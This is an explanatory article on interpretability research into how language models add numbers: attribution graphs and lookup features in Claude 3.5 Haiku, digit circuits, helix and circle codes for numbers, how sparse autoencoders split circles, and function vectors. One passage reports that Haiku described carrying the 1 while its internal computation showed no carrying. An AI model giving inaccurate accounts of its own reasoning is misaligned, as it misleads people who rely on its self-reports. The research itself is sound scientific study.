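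The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate Haiku's MLPs. For a single prompt, they then built an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced other features and the output. The influences on a feature add up to its strength before a threshold is applied, and the feature stays inactive if its strength is below that threshold. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which have no interpretation. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about 59 reaches the "=" sign but not why attention moved it there. Finally, they cut the graph down to its most influential parts and grouped and named similar features by hand.

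An attribution graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Haiku, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself until someone changes the features in Haiku and observes the result. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples, including addition, from the successes.

### Operand plots

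The prompts have the form "calc: a+b=", and the model has to produce the sum right after the "=" sign. To see what a feature on the "=" token responds to, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts with a and b between 0 and 99 and plotted the feature's strength on a grid, with the operands a and b on its two axes. They call this an operand plot.

| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to | Name | Example |
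|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical or horizontal stripes | One of the two numbers | Add feature | One number ends in 9 |
| Separate points or patches | A combination of both numbers | Lookup feature | a is near 36 and b is near 60 |
| Diagonal lines | The sum | Sum feature | The sum ends in 5 |

A pattern that repeats every ten rows or columns means the feature responds only to the last digit, while a blurred pattern means it responds to an approximate value.

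An operand plot shows a feature's activity on every prompt in a set of 10,000 two-number sums, including those where the feature is inactive, which a list of its strongest examples leaves out. The plot therefore describes the feature completely within that set. It also makes labels easy to check by counting active prompts. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", in either order, should be active on exactly 200 of these prompts, and a feature for "the sum ends in 5" should be active on 1,000.

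### The graph for 36 + 59

Simplified, the graph for "calc: 36+59=" has four steps:

1. On the tokens "36" and "59", some features respond to the exact number, some to its last digit and some to its rough size.
2. Attention carries this information to the "=" token, where add features such as "add something ending in 9" and "add something near 57" become active.
3. Lookup features combine the two numbers. One responds to "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" (written _6 + _9), and another to "near 36 plus near 60".
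4. The _6 + _9 feature activates "the sum ends in 5", and the rough lookup feature activates "the sum is near 92". Together, these support a feature for sums ending in 95 and the output "95".

The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the closest one to 92 is 95. The model also doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

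The lookup features in step 3 may look like an unnecessary detour, but the model can't get from the two numbers to their sum in a single step. Suppose that a feature reads both numbers directly. Before the threshold, its strength is one amount that depends on a, plus another that depends on b, plus a constant:

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), since both sides contain the same terms. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so f(1, 4) and f(2, 3) would both be positive. At least one of f(1, 3) and f(2, 4) would then be positive too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that there must be an intermediate step, and the lookup features provide it.

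The researchers then tested the graph in Haiku itself by suppressing groups of features, setting them to the negative of their normal strength. Suppressing the features for "36 ends in 6" weakened the _6 + _9 feature and the sum features for _5 and _95, while the "near 92" feature stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "59 ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns. Suppressing the features for the rough sizes of 36 and 59 weakened the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last digit.

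These results support the idea that addition uses two largely separate paths, but not the idea that the model rounds one estimate to the nearest number with the right last digit. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 8, rounding would give 88, not 98. The full graph also has a path of medium precision, which probably helps determine the tens digit.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for the answer "95" in that conversation contained the same add, lookup and sum features as before, and showed no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through training on the answers. So a model's description of its own method is poor evidence for what a feature does.

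### The lookup feature outside arithmetic

So far, the _6 + _9 feature could be tied to prompts that look like sums. But when Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where it was active, many of them contained no plus sign at all:

- **An astronomical table.** Each row gives the start and end of an observation. Earlier observations lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and this one started at minute 6, so the next entry should be minute 45.
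- **A cost column.** In a business forecast, costs rise by about $9,000 a month. The entry after $26,880 is $35,820, and in thousands, 26 plus about 9 gives 35.
- **A journal citation.** A reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* breaks off after the first digit of the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995.

The citation is the most striking case because the text never mentions 1959. Its graph contains five features that also appear in plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

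On this prompt, the model normally completed the year as 1995 with a probability of 98.6%. When the researchers suppressed the _6 + _9 feature, 1997 became the most likely answer at 54.8%, followed by 1993 at 22.2%. The decade did not change, as expected if a rough estimate comes from elsewhere. When they also activated the _9 + _9 feature, the answer became 1998 with a probability of 66.6%, and 1995 fell to 18.2%. The last digit of 9 + 9 is 8, so the replacement feature had the effect expected from its label. Most of this effect was indirect, through the sum features.

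This is stronger evidence than exists for the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It rules out the plus sign and the topic of arithmetic as explanations, and the swap predicts a particular new answer in a text that doesn't look like a sum. However, the three texts are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say there is "often" a reason to expect a number ending in 5 where the feature is active, but they don't give a rate or measure how many hidden sums of this kind the feature misses.

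### The 9 in (4 + 5) * 3

In the examples above, the sum is also the next thing the model writes. To complete the Python line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku works out 9 as an intermediate step, without writing it, and then writes 27.

The graph contains a lookup feature for 4 + 5 and another for 3 × 9. The 4 + 5 feature has two opposing effects on the answer. It directly raises the logit of "9", which would be correct for a plain sum but is wrong here, and it feeds the multiplication that leads to "27". In this prompt, a group of "expression type" features, which respond to expressions where a sum is about to be multiplied, helps activate both lookup features. It also activates a feature that seems to stand for "9, as an intermediate step".

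That last feature lowers the logit of "9", so it might cancel the direct push. But its effect in the graph is weak, and the strongest influences against "9" come from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues are therefore unsure whether this mechanism matters in Haiku. They report no interventions for this prompt like those for the citation, so the graph is best read as a plausible account of how the model can reuse one entry of the addition table in different calculations.

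### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, October 2024) had already found similar pieces in open models. It studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and looked at single neurons inside the MLPs instead of learned features. The researchers ran prompts such as "226 - 68 =", replaced one neuron's activation with its value on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In each middle and late layer, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the arithmetic.

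Nikankin and colleagues plotted these neurons' activations over pairs of operands, a technique that Ameisen and colleagues later adopted. Many of the plots showed a neuron following a simple rule. One neuron, for example, was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules, counting a match when a neuron's most active prompts overlapped enough with those the rule predicts. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a loose collection of rules that each make the right answer somewhat more likely.

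To test this, they removed all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts where the rule applied, and fell less on other prompts. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer and some neurons failed to respond to cases their rule covered. The model got problems wrong because its neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right, even though plenty of neurons applied.

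The add and sum features in Haiku correspond closely to two of the neuron types Nikankin and colleagues describe, those for operands and those for results. The Haiku graph also shows an order, from numbers through lookup features to sums, which the phrase "bag of heuristics" does not convey. Still, Ameisen and colleagues describe their findings as several heuristics running in parallel, because almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Other work explains the same sums with circular codes for numbers, and Ameisen and colleagues consider it broadly compatible with theirs.

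Results about neurons and transcoder features can describe the same units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced a grammatical task in Llama 3.1 8B through MLP neurons about as compactly as through SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) started from 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had linked to addition, all in one layer of the same model. In three open transcoders, most features that write to the same part of the residual stream as these neurons closely matched one of them. Removing the contributions of the matching features cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing less closely matched features had no strong effect.

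### Digit by digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argued that the heuristics are parts of something more organised. They looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a three-digit result. For each position, they kept the neurons whose activations best distinguished the one-digit sums there, such as 7 + 1 from 2 + 3.

They then copied the activations of one group of neurons from one problem to another. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, copying the units group gave 573, the base result with the source's last digit. In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap changed the answer as intended in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, it worked in only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups covered about 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers studied in Llama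 3 8B, so the evidence supports a division of labour among many neurons, not a compact circuit.

The main experiments avoided sums that need carrying. In a separate test, the source problem had a carry, as in 347 + 415 = 762. Copying its units group into 347 + 231 = 578 could change the answer to 572, if only the last digit changed, or to 582, if the carry was copied too. The probability of answers like 572 rose far more than that of answers like 582. The researchers conclude that other parts of the network probably handle carries.

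This result also differs somewhat from the account of Haiku. If a model combined an estimate near 578 with a last digit of 2, it would get 582, the closest number ending in 2. Llama 3 8B's preference for results like 572 suggests that it computes the tens digit separately instead of taking it from a rough total. However, the models are different, and both accounts include a separate path for the last digit.

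Some heuristics fit this scheme well. For example, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results between 900 and 999 belonged to the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the heuristics in the "bag" are fragments of the digit circuits, but they base this on a small, qualitative look at the top neurons.

### Symbols, word problems and code

All of these neuron studies used sums written in symbols. If the neurons take part in addition itself, they should keep their roles when the notation changes. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026). They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and identified the most important neurons for each format separately.

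The three sets overlapped most when the researchers kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which points to a small shared core. Llama-3-8B retained nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when they kept 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and replaced the other late-layer neurons' activations with averages. Averaging only the shared neurons' activations quickly destroyed that performance, while averaging those of an equal number of random neurons made little difference.

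Next, they took problems that the model solved as code or as word problems but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. They also sorted each shared neuron into one or more of Nikankin and colleagues' types of rules, once per format, to see whether its roles stayed the same.

| Operation | Failures repaired by copying | Neurons with identical roles in all three formats | Average overlap of roles between two formats (1 = identical) |
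|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | more than 97% | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | more than 97% | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | about 90% from word problems, less consistent from code | 24.8% | 0.67 |

Naganna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is largely independent of format at the level of neurons, and that failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from using a different one. The repair rates are weaker support for this than they appear, because the researchers copied activations from the successful run at the final token, in the layers where the answer emerges. The copied neurons may simply carry an answer the model has already worked out. The repairs do show that later layers can use this information in either format.

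The comparison of roles gives more direct but mixed evidence. The same neurons take part across formats, and their roles overlap much more than expected by chance. But even for addition, only about half of them have exactly the same roles in all three formats, and the average across the four operations is 30.6%. The study also covers only problems that ask directly for a result, not indirect ones such as working out the year of a journal volume.

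### An entry in the table or the operation itself

The _6 + _9 feature represents one entry in the single-digit addition table, which has 55 entries if order doesn't matter. Labeling it "addition" would be highly specific but have very low sensitivity. On the grid of two-number sums, every prompt that activates the feature involves an addition, but the feature is inactive on 98% of the additions. Computing the sum of any two numbers takes many features working together. Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features that were prominent on two-digit sums in a smaller research model with 18 layers.

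Unlike the lookup features, the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active for an adding function whatever its inputs, but there is little evidence that it does any of the adding. Features like it might select the calculation that the lookup features then perform. Lindsey and colleagues note that in the table, cost and citation examples, the model must first work out that it needs to add and which numbers to use, but they leave open how it does this.

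There is some evidence of such a selecting step. In (4 + 5) * 3, the "expression type" features help activate the right lookup features. Ameisen and colleagues also mention features for "this is a math problem", which they left out of their simplified diagrams as necessary but uninteresting. In the open models, the operation also affects which neurons matter. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and Baeumel and colleagues found only 9% to 20% overlap between the top neurons for addition and subtraction.

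None of this shows that one feature causes the rest of the model to add. A direct test would suppress or swap only the features that mark the operation in "36+59=", leave the features for the two numbers unchanged, and check whether the answer still ends in 5, as 6 + 9 does, or now ends in 4, as 6 × 9 does.

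## Is a number or an operation held by one feature or by a pattern across many?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features mark sums that end in 5 and others mark sums near 92. Studies of open models describe much the same information as positions on circles, with each number at one angle on each circle. If those studies are right, a feature like "the sum ends in 5" is one point on a larger structure, and no single feature represents a number or addition.

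### Numbers on circles

On a clock face with ten marks, a pointer that moves one mark per number points to the same place for 6, 36 and 156. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T, and a model can store that angle as two values, its cosine and sine.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave GPT-J the whole numbers up to 360, collected the activations after its first layer, and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into repeating waves. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For numbers below 100, the activations also varied along a nearly straight line with the size of the number. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which the angle gives the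 last digit and the height gives the rough size. The researchers fitted the activations with

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), …, sin(2πa/100)]

which has one line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C turns these nine quantities into a full activation. The period-2 "circle" is really just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

A flexible enough curve can fit activations even if the model doesn't use that structure, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested the helix inside GPT-J. They ran one sum, replaced the activation on its first number with the helix's value for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real activation for the new number, and 3.09 with a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. On some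 other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the activations' main directions of variation. The helix therefore describes well what GPT-J uses for addition, but probably not everything it stores about a number.

### Adding by combining angles

On circles, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it gives |
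|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | an odd number |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | a last digit of 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

As in Haiku, carrying needs no separate step, because the carried 1 is a full turn on the period-10 circle and leaves the position unchanged. The period-100 circle could in theory give the answer alone, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The period-2 circle separates 95 from both, since they lie directly opposite it.

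Getting the sum of the angles is harder than it looks, because a model cannot do it by adding the two points. On the period-10 circle, 36 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at (0.81, −0.59). Adding these gives (0, −1.18), which lies at 270°, halfway between the two angles and between the digits 7 and 8. The sum of the angles requires products:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Here that is −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, the cosine of 180°. Attention can bring both points to the "=" token, but the model must then multiply them or do something equivalent.

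Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the whole procedure in GPT-J and called it the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on tiny networks. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices of both numbers, a and b, to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. With only 1% of GPT-J's neurons working normally and the rest fixed at their averages, the model still got 80% of the prompts right. Most of that effect remained when the researchers replaced the neurons' inputs with simple waves in a, b and a + b.

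They could not isolate the multiplying step itself. The evidence shows that the inputs are angles and the output is the angle of the sum, but a large enough set of lookup features, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", would produce the same output, since each feature pairs one position on the period-10 circle with another. The circles and the lookup features may therefore describe the same computation at different levels of detail. The helix of the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and a model that splits numbers into single digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, must need extra steps to combine them.

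### One adder for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Calendar questions are a harder test of whether features carry over to a new notation than word problems or code, because they require addition with no plus sign and often no digits. Models also seem to use separate circles for them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. For a question like "Two days from Monday is", the researchers moved the activation on "Monday" to a different point on the circle. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

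*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers these questions with ordinary addition rather than by turning along this circle, two steps for two days. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The same mechanism handles numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

The researchers first located the directions in the residual stream that carried each task's result. Then they copied only that part of the activation from one prompt to another at the last token, in both directions:

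- **From sums to the calendar.** Copying from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce February. For months, these transfers gave the predicted answer about as often as the model answers such questions correctly unaided. For weekdays and hours, they succeeded at least 40% of the time.
- **From the calendar to sums.** Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should produce 14. Over 60% of such transfers gave the predicted number, if answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, also count. None gave a month.

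The second kind of transfer also distinguished 9 from 21, even though both lead to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. When the model got a question wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the transfer still revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. The circle account can explain the answers that were 100 too high, because 14 and 114 have the same angles on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds place for calendar questions.

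They also trained probes to read these periods from plain sums, and used the same probes to set new angles in calendar questions. For example, setting the sum for "four months after March" to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This generally worked, but only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the activation also carry the answer.

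Most of the adding happens in 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off the rest of the MLP cut it only to 86%. Every neuron that mattered for months or weekdays was also among the 28. The neurons fall into groups, one per period, and each group's outputs add up to a vector at the correct angle for its period. Two neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, probability shifted from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected if the small periods help rule out nearby wrong answers.

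This study gives the best evidence so far of an operation that stays the same when the notation and topic change. The operation involves a group of neurons, none of which adds by itself. For example, a period-10 neuron responds equally to 06:00 and 16:00. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forward, not ones like "four months before July".

The weekday circle does not seem to do the addition. At the last token, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had computed the sum. The circle found by Engels and colleagues may represent the day mentioned in the question, and a similar circle may help the model write the answer, while base-10 addition computes the sum in between.

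### Why different models have similar circles

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared how eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families represent numbers before the first layer. The 63 strongest frequencies in these representations were the same in all eight models. Probes built from sine waves recovered numbers from the activations on ordinary text, such as medical or cooking texts, with over 90% accuracy in most cases. The first and last layers were the main exceptions. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* had already reported similar accuracy for isolated number tokens in several models, but found that OLMo 2 32B deviates from the pattern.

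In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even, with no model involved, in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. The peaks are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem. A transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network) trained on the same text both had a peak at period 10, and the LSTM's was larger. But on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and no better than guessing on the LSTM.

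Suppose a model stores each number as a single value, A times the last digit plus B times the number formed by the digits before it. The size of the period-10 peak depends only on A, but a probe's ability to pick out numbers ending in 5 also depends on B. If B is small, these numbers lie close together and the probe can pick them out. If B is large, they are scattered among numbers with other endings, and the probe does little better than guessing.

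Fu and colleagues then changed the training text to find out what makes the last digit readable. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common it was, the peaks survived, but the probe did no better than chance. When they swapped the numbers of one text with those of another, the probe's score fell from 85 to 29. When each training sequence contained at most one number, the score was 45. A model therefore seems to learn readable last digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby.

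Models trained only on arithmetic can learn the same code, depending on how the text is split into tokens. Models trained on nine-digit sums, which they had to write in chunks of up to three digits, learned nearly perfect codes for periods 2, 5 and 10, but models trained on three-digit sums that fit in one token did not. In base 15, the periods were 3, 5 and 15.

The circular arrangement of months has a similar explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that a simple word-embedding model trained on such counts must arrange the months along sine and cosine waves, which form a loop. The loop persisted even after they removed all sentences naming two months, because many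 other words also vary with the time of year. A model can thus have a circle without using it for arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, about as many as by guessing.

### What a sparse autoencoder does with a circle

If the ten possible last digits of a number sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, four features pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild all ten points exactly. The digit 1, at 36°, needs strengths of 0.81 and 0.59, a total of 1.40, and the average total over the ten digits is 1.26. With ten features, each pointing at one digit, the total is always 1. The encoder can keep the other nine features at zero by computing ReLU(5.24 cos θ − 4.24) for each feature, where θ is the angle between the activation and the feature's direction. This gives 1 for the feature's own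 digit and 0 for its neighbours. Training favours the ten features if the dictionary has room for them, because the reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is about a fifth lower.

Such a dictionary would have features for "ends in 0", "ends in 1" and so on, all correctly labeled. But the labels would not show that the ten features belong together, that they have an order, or that adding two numbers means adding their angles. A transcoder trained on a circle would be expected to produce a feature like Haiku's for sums that end in 5, but so would a transcoder trained on a model that stored the ten digits as separate directions.

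Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that SAEs do divide up circles in this way. They trained small SAEs on points from a circle, and each feature came to cover an arc. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the arcs became narrower and the loss kept falling slightly. They worried that a large dictionary might spend most of its features on common circles and miss rarer concepts. In one simulation, 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. But when the distance of the points from the centre also varied, the SAEs did not divide them up in this way. The reason may be that the formula with 5.24 and 4.24 works only for a radius of 1. At radius 2 it gives 6.24 instead of 2, and the neighbours become active as well. It is not known which case is closer to real models.

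Engels and colleagues call a structure like the weekday circle an irreducible multidimensional feature. In this phrase, "feature" means a part of the model's own activation, not a unit of a dictionary. It is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it in either of two ways:

1. **Into independent parts.** Longitude and latitude might split like this, if knowing one tells you little about the other.
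2. **Into parts that never occur together.** Breeds of dog would split like this if each breed had its own direction.

The two coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other, because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1, and both are non-zero for most points. Real data rarely meet the definition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each candidate came.

Researchers looked for patterns held across several SAE features by grouping features with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the groups gave circles for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups by how hard they were to split, but most of the other high-ranking groups had no obvious interpretation. In Mistral 7B, the plane found by grouping weekday features changed answers almost as well as one learned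 from labelled examples, and much better when applied at a neighbouring layer. A group of SAE features can thus recover a structure that no single feature in the group captures.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this more systematically. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle or a helix, inside the space of activations. In their definition, an SAE *captures* a manifold that spans k dimensions if a fixed group S of at most k features can rebuild every point x on it to within a small error ε:

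‖x − Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the features i in S

The alternative is *tiling*, where different features cover different regions. Tiling is called *shattering* when the regions hardly overlap, as with the ten digit features, and *dilution* when they overlap a great deal but no small group of features covers the whole.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many features it took to rebuild manifolds for concepts such as colours, temperatures and days. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond k features, so the SAEs had not captured the manifolds, and the pattern matched dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, active every ten years, and others for the decade. Labels like "years ending in 7" or "the 1980s" would describe these features well but would not show that they locate a year on a single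 curve.

Finding the groups afterwards is unreliable. For colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues found that features with similar directions did not reliably belong together, although Engels and colleagues had found their circles by grouping features this way. Statistics on which features tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked better. They also revealed a manifold nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But features with mixed roles made these groups less distinct too.

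### A ring or seven points

Dividing a circle into separate features loses information if the model uses the space between the points. For example, if Tuesday at midnight lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, a feature for each day misses something. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" moved the activation for Monday a little towards Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues reported that the output changed smoothly when they moved an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along the weekday and month curves correlate strongly with distances in the model's behaviour.

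In the newest study, *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found evidence against a continuous ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation for a weekday around the circle at a constant speed, starting at layer 2. Later activations and the model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. When they did the same at layer 28, the output changed more smoothly, perhaps because layers this close to the output mostly hold the model's prediction, where a mixture of two days is just a mixture of two probabilities. This could explain why studies of later layers found a continuous ring.

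The space between weekdays also does not seem to hold the time of day. For sentences giving a clock time and a day, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Clock times shifted the weekday's position on the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large as those from clock times. Moving the activation along the circle hardly affected the model's predicted hour, but moving it the same distance along a separate late–early direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

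If this is right, one feature for each weekday is close to how the model itself stores weekdays. The same may hold for last digits, since no last digit falls between 5 and 6. But the range of a feature like "the sum is near 92" depends on how the dictionary happens to divide a scale on which the numbers lie close together.

### Does a circle still count as linear?

A concept represented as a circle looks like a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replied to Engels and colleagues that the hypothesis had combined two claims. The first is that each feature is a single direction, and the second is that features behave linearly, meaning that a model combines concepts by adding their activations and represents a stronger presence of a concept by scaling up its activation. Olah argued that the second claim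 matters more and that a circle can satisfy it. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the centre, and moving further along the ray doesn't change its meaning, so a multidimensional feature is like an infinite collection of ordinary directions. Engels and colleagues accept this wider sense of "linear" and reject only the claim that every feature has one dimension.

The wider definition keeps most of the existing methods. A probe for "ends in 5" still works, because that property is still a direction. Adding a direction can still change the output, and an SAE can still rebuild the activation as a sum. But the definition gives up the idea that a dictionary contains the model's own list of concepts. No ray on a smooth circle is more fundamental than another, so two dictionaries could divide the same circle in different places and both be right. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one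 reason why SAEs trained on the same model can disagree. The number of features for a concept therefore reflects the size of the dictionary at least as much as anything about the model.

Steering also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose an activation represents a number ending in 8, at 288° on the period-10 circle, and a researcher adds the "ends in 5" feature at equal strength. The result is at 234°, halfway between the digits 6 and 7. At five times the strength, the angle is 191°, close to 5, but the activation is almost five times as far from the centre as any normal number. To change the 8 to a 5 and stay on the circle, the researcher has to remove the "ends in 8" feature while adding the "ends in 5" feature, much like the swap of lookup features in Haiku that changed 1995 to 1998.

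## Can a feature stand for an operation whose inputs change with the context?

A feature for sums that end in 5 supports the same kind of answer wherever it is active. The answer to an operation like "give the opposite" or "repeat the word that came next last time" depends on the context. The opposite of "hot" is "cold" and the opposite of "big" is "small", so a feature for "give the opposite" would have to help produce different words for different inputs. In 2023, researchers showed that a single direction in a model can do this, although they found their directions without an SAE.

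### Function vectors

A language model can work out a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it continues with "dirty". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where a model holds such a task. They averaged GPT-J's activation at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the activation on a new word given without examples. At layer 12, this made the model produce the antonym 24.3% of the time.

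They got a stronger effect from attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component:

1. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for one task.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed any relation between inputs and outputs.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
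4. They averaged this rise over all tasks and kept the heads with the largest values, 10 of GPT-J's 448.

The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. The heads are the same for every task. Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks, counting only questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples.

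| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vectors also worked in sentences unlike a list of examples. When the prompt was "The word 'x', means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with the antonym vector. With the English–French vector, it explained "daily" as "tous les jours", and in another case it kept writing in French after the translation.

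*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) independently found a similar effect using whole activations, and its term, "task vectors", is now about as common.

### Why the vector is not the answer

A fixed vector that produces antonyms must set off a computation in later layers that also takes in the word. It can't just move the activation from a word to its opposite, because if cold = hot + v, the same vector would also have to satisfy hot = cold + v, and both hold only if v is zero. The need for later computation fits with Todd and colleagues' finding that the vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, where little computation remains.

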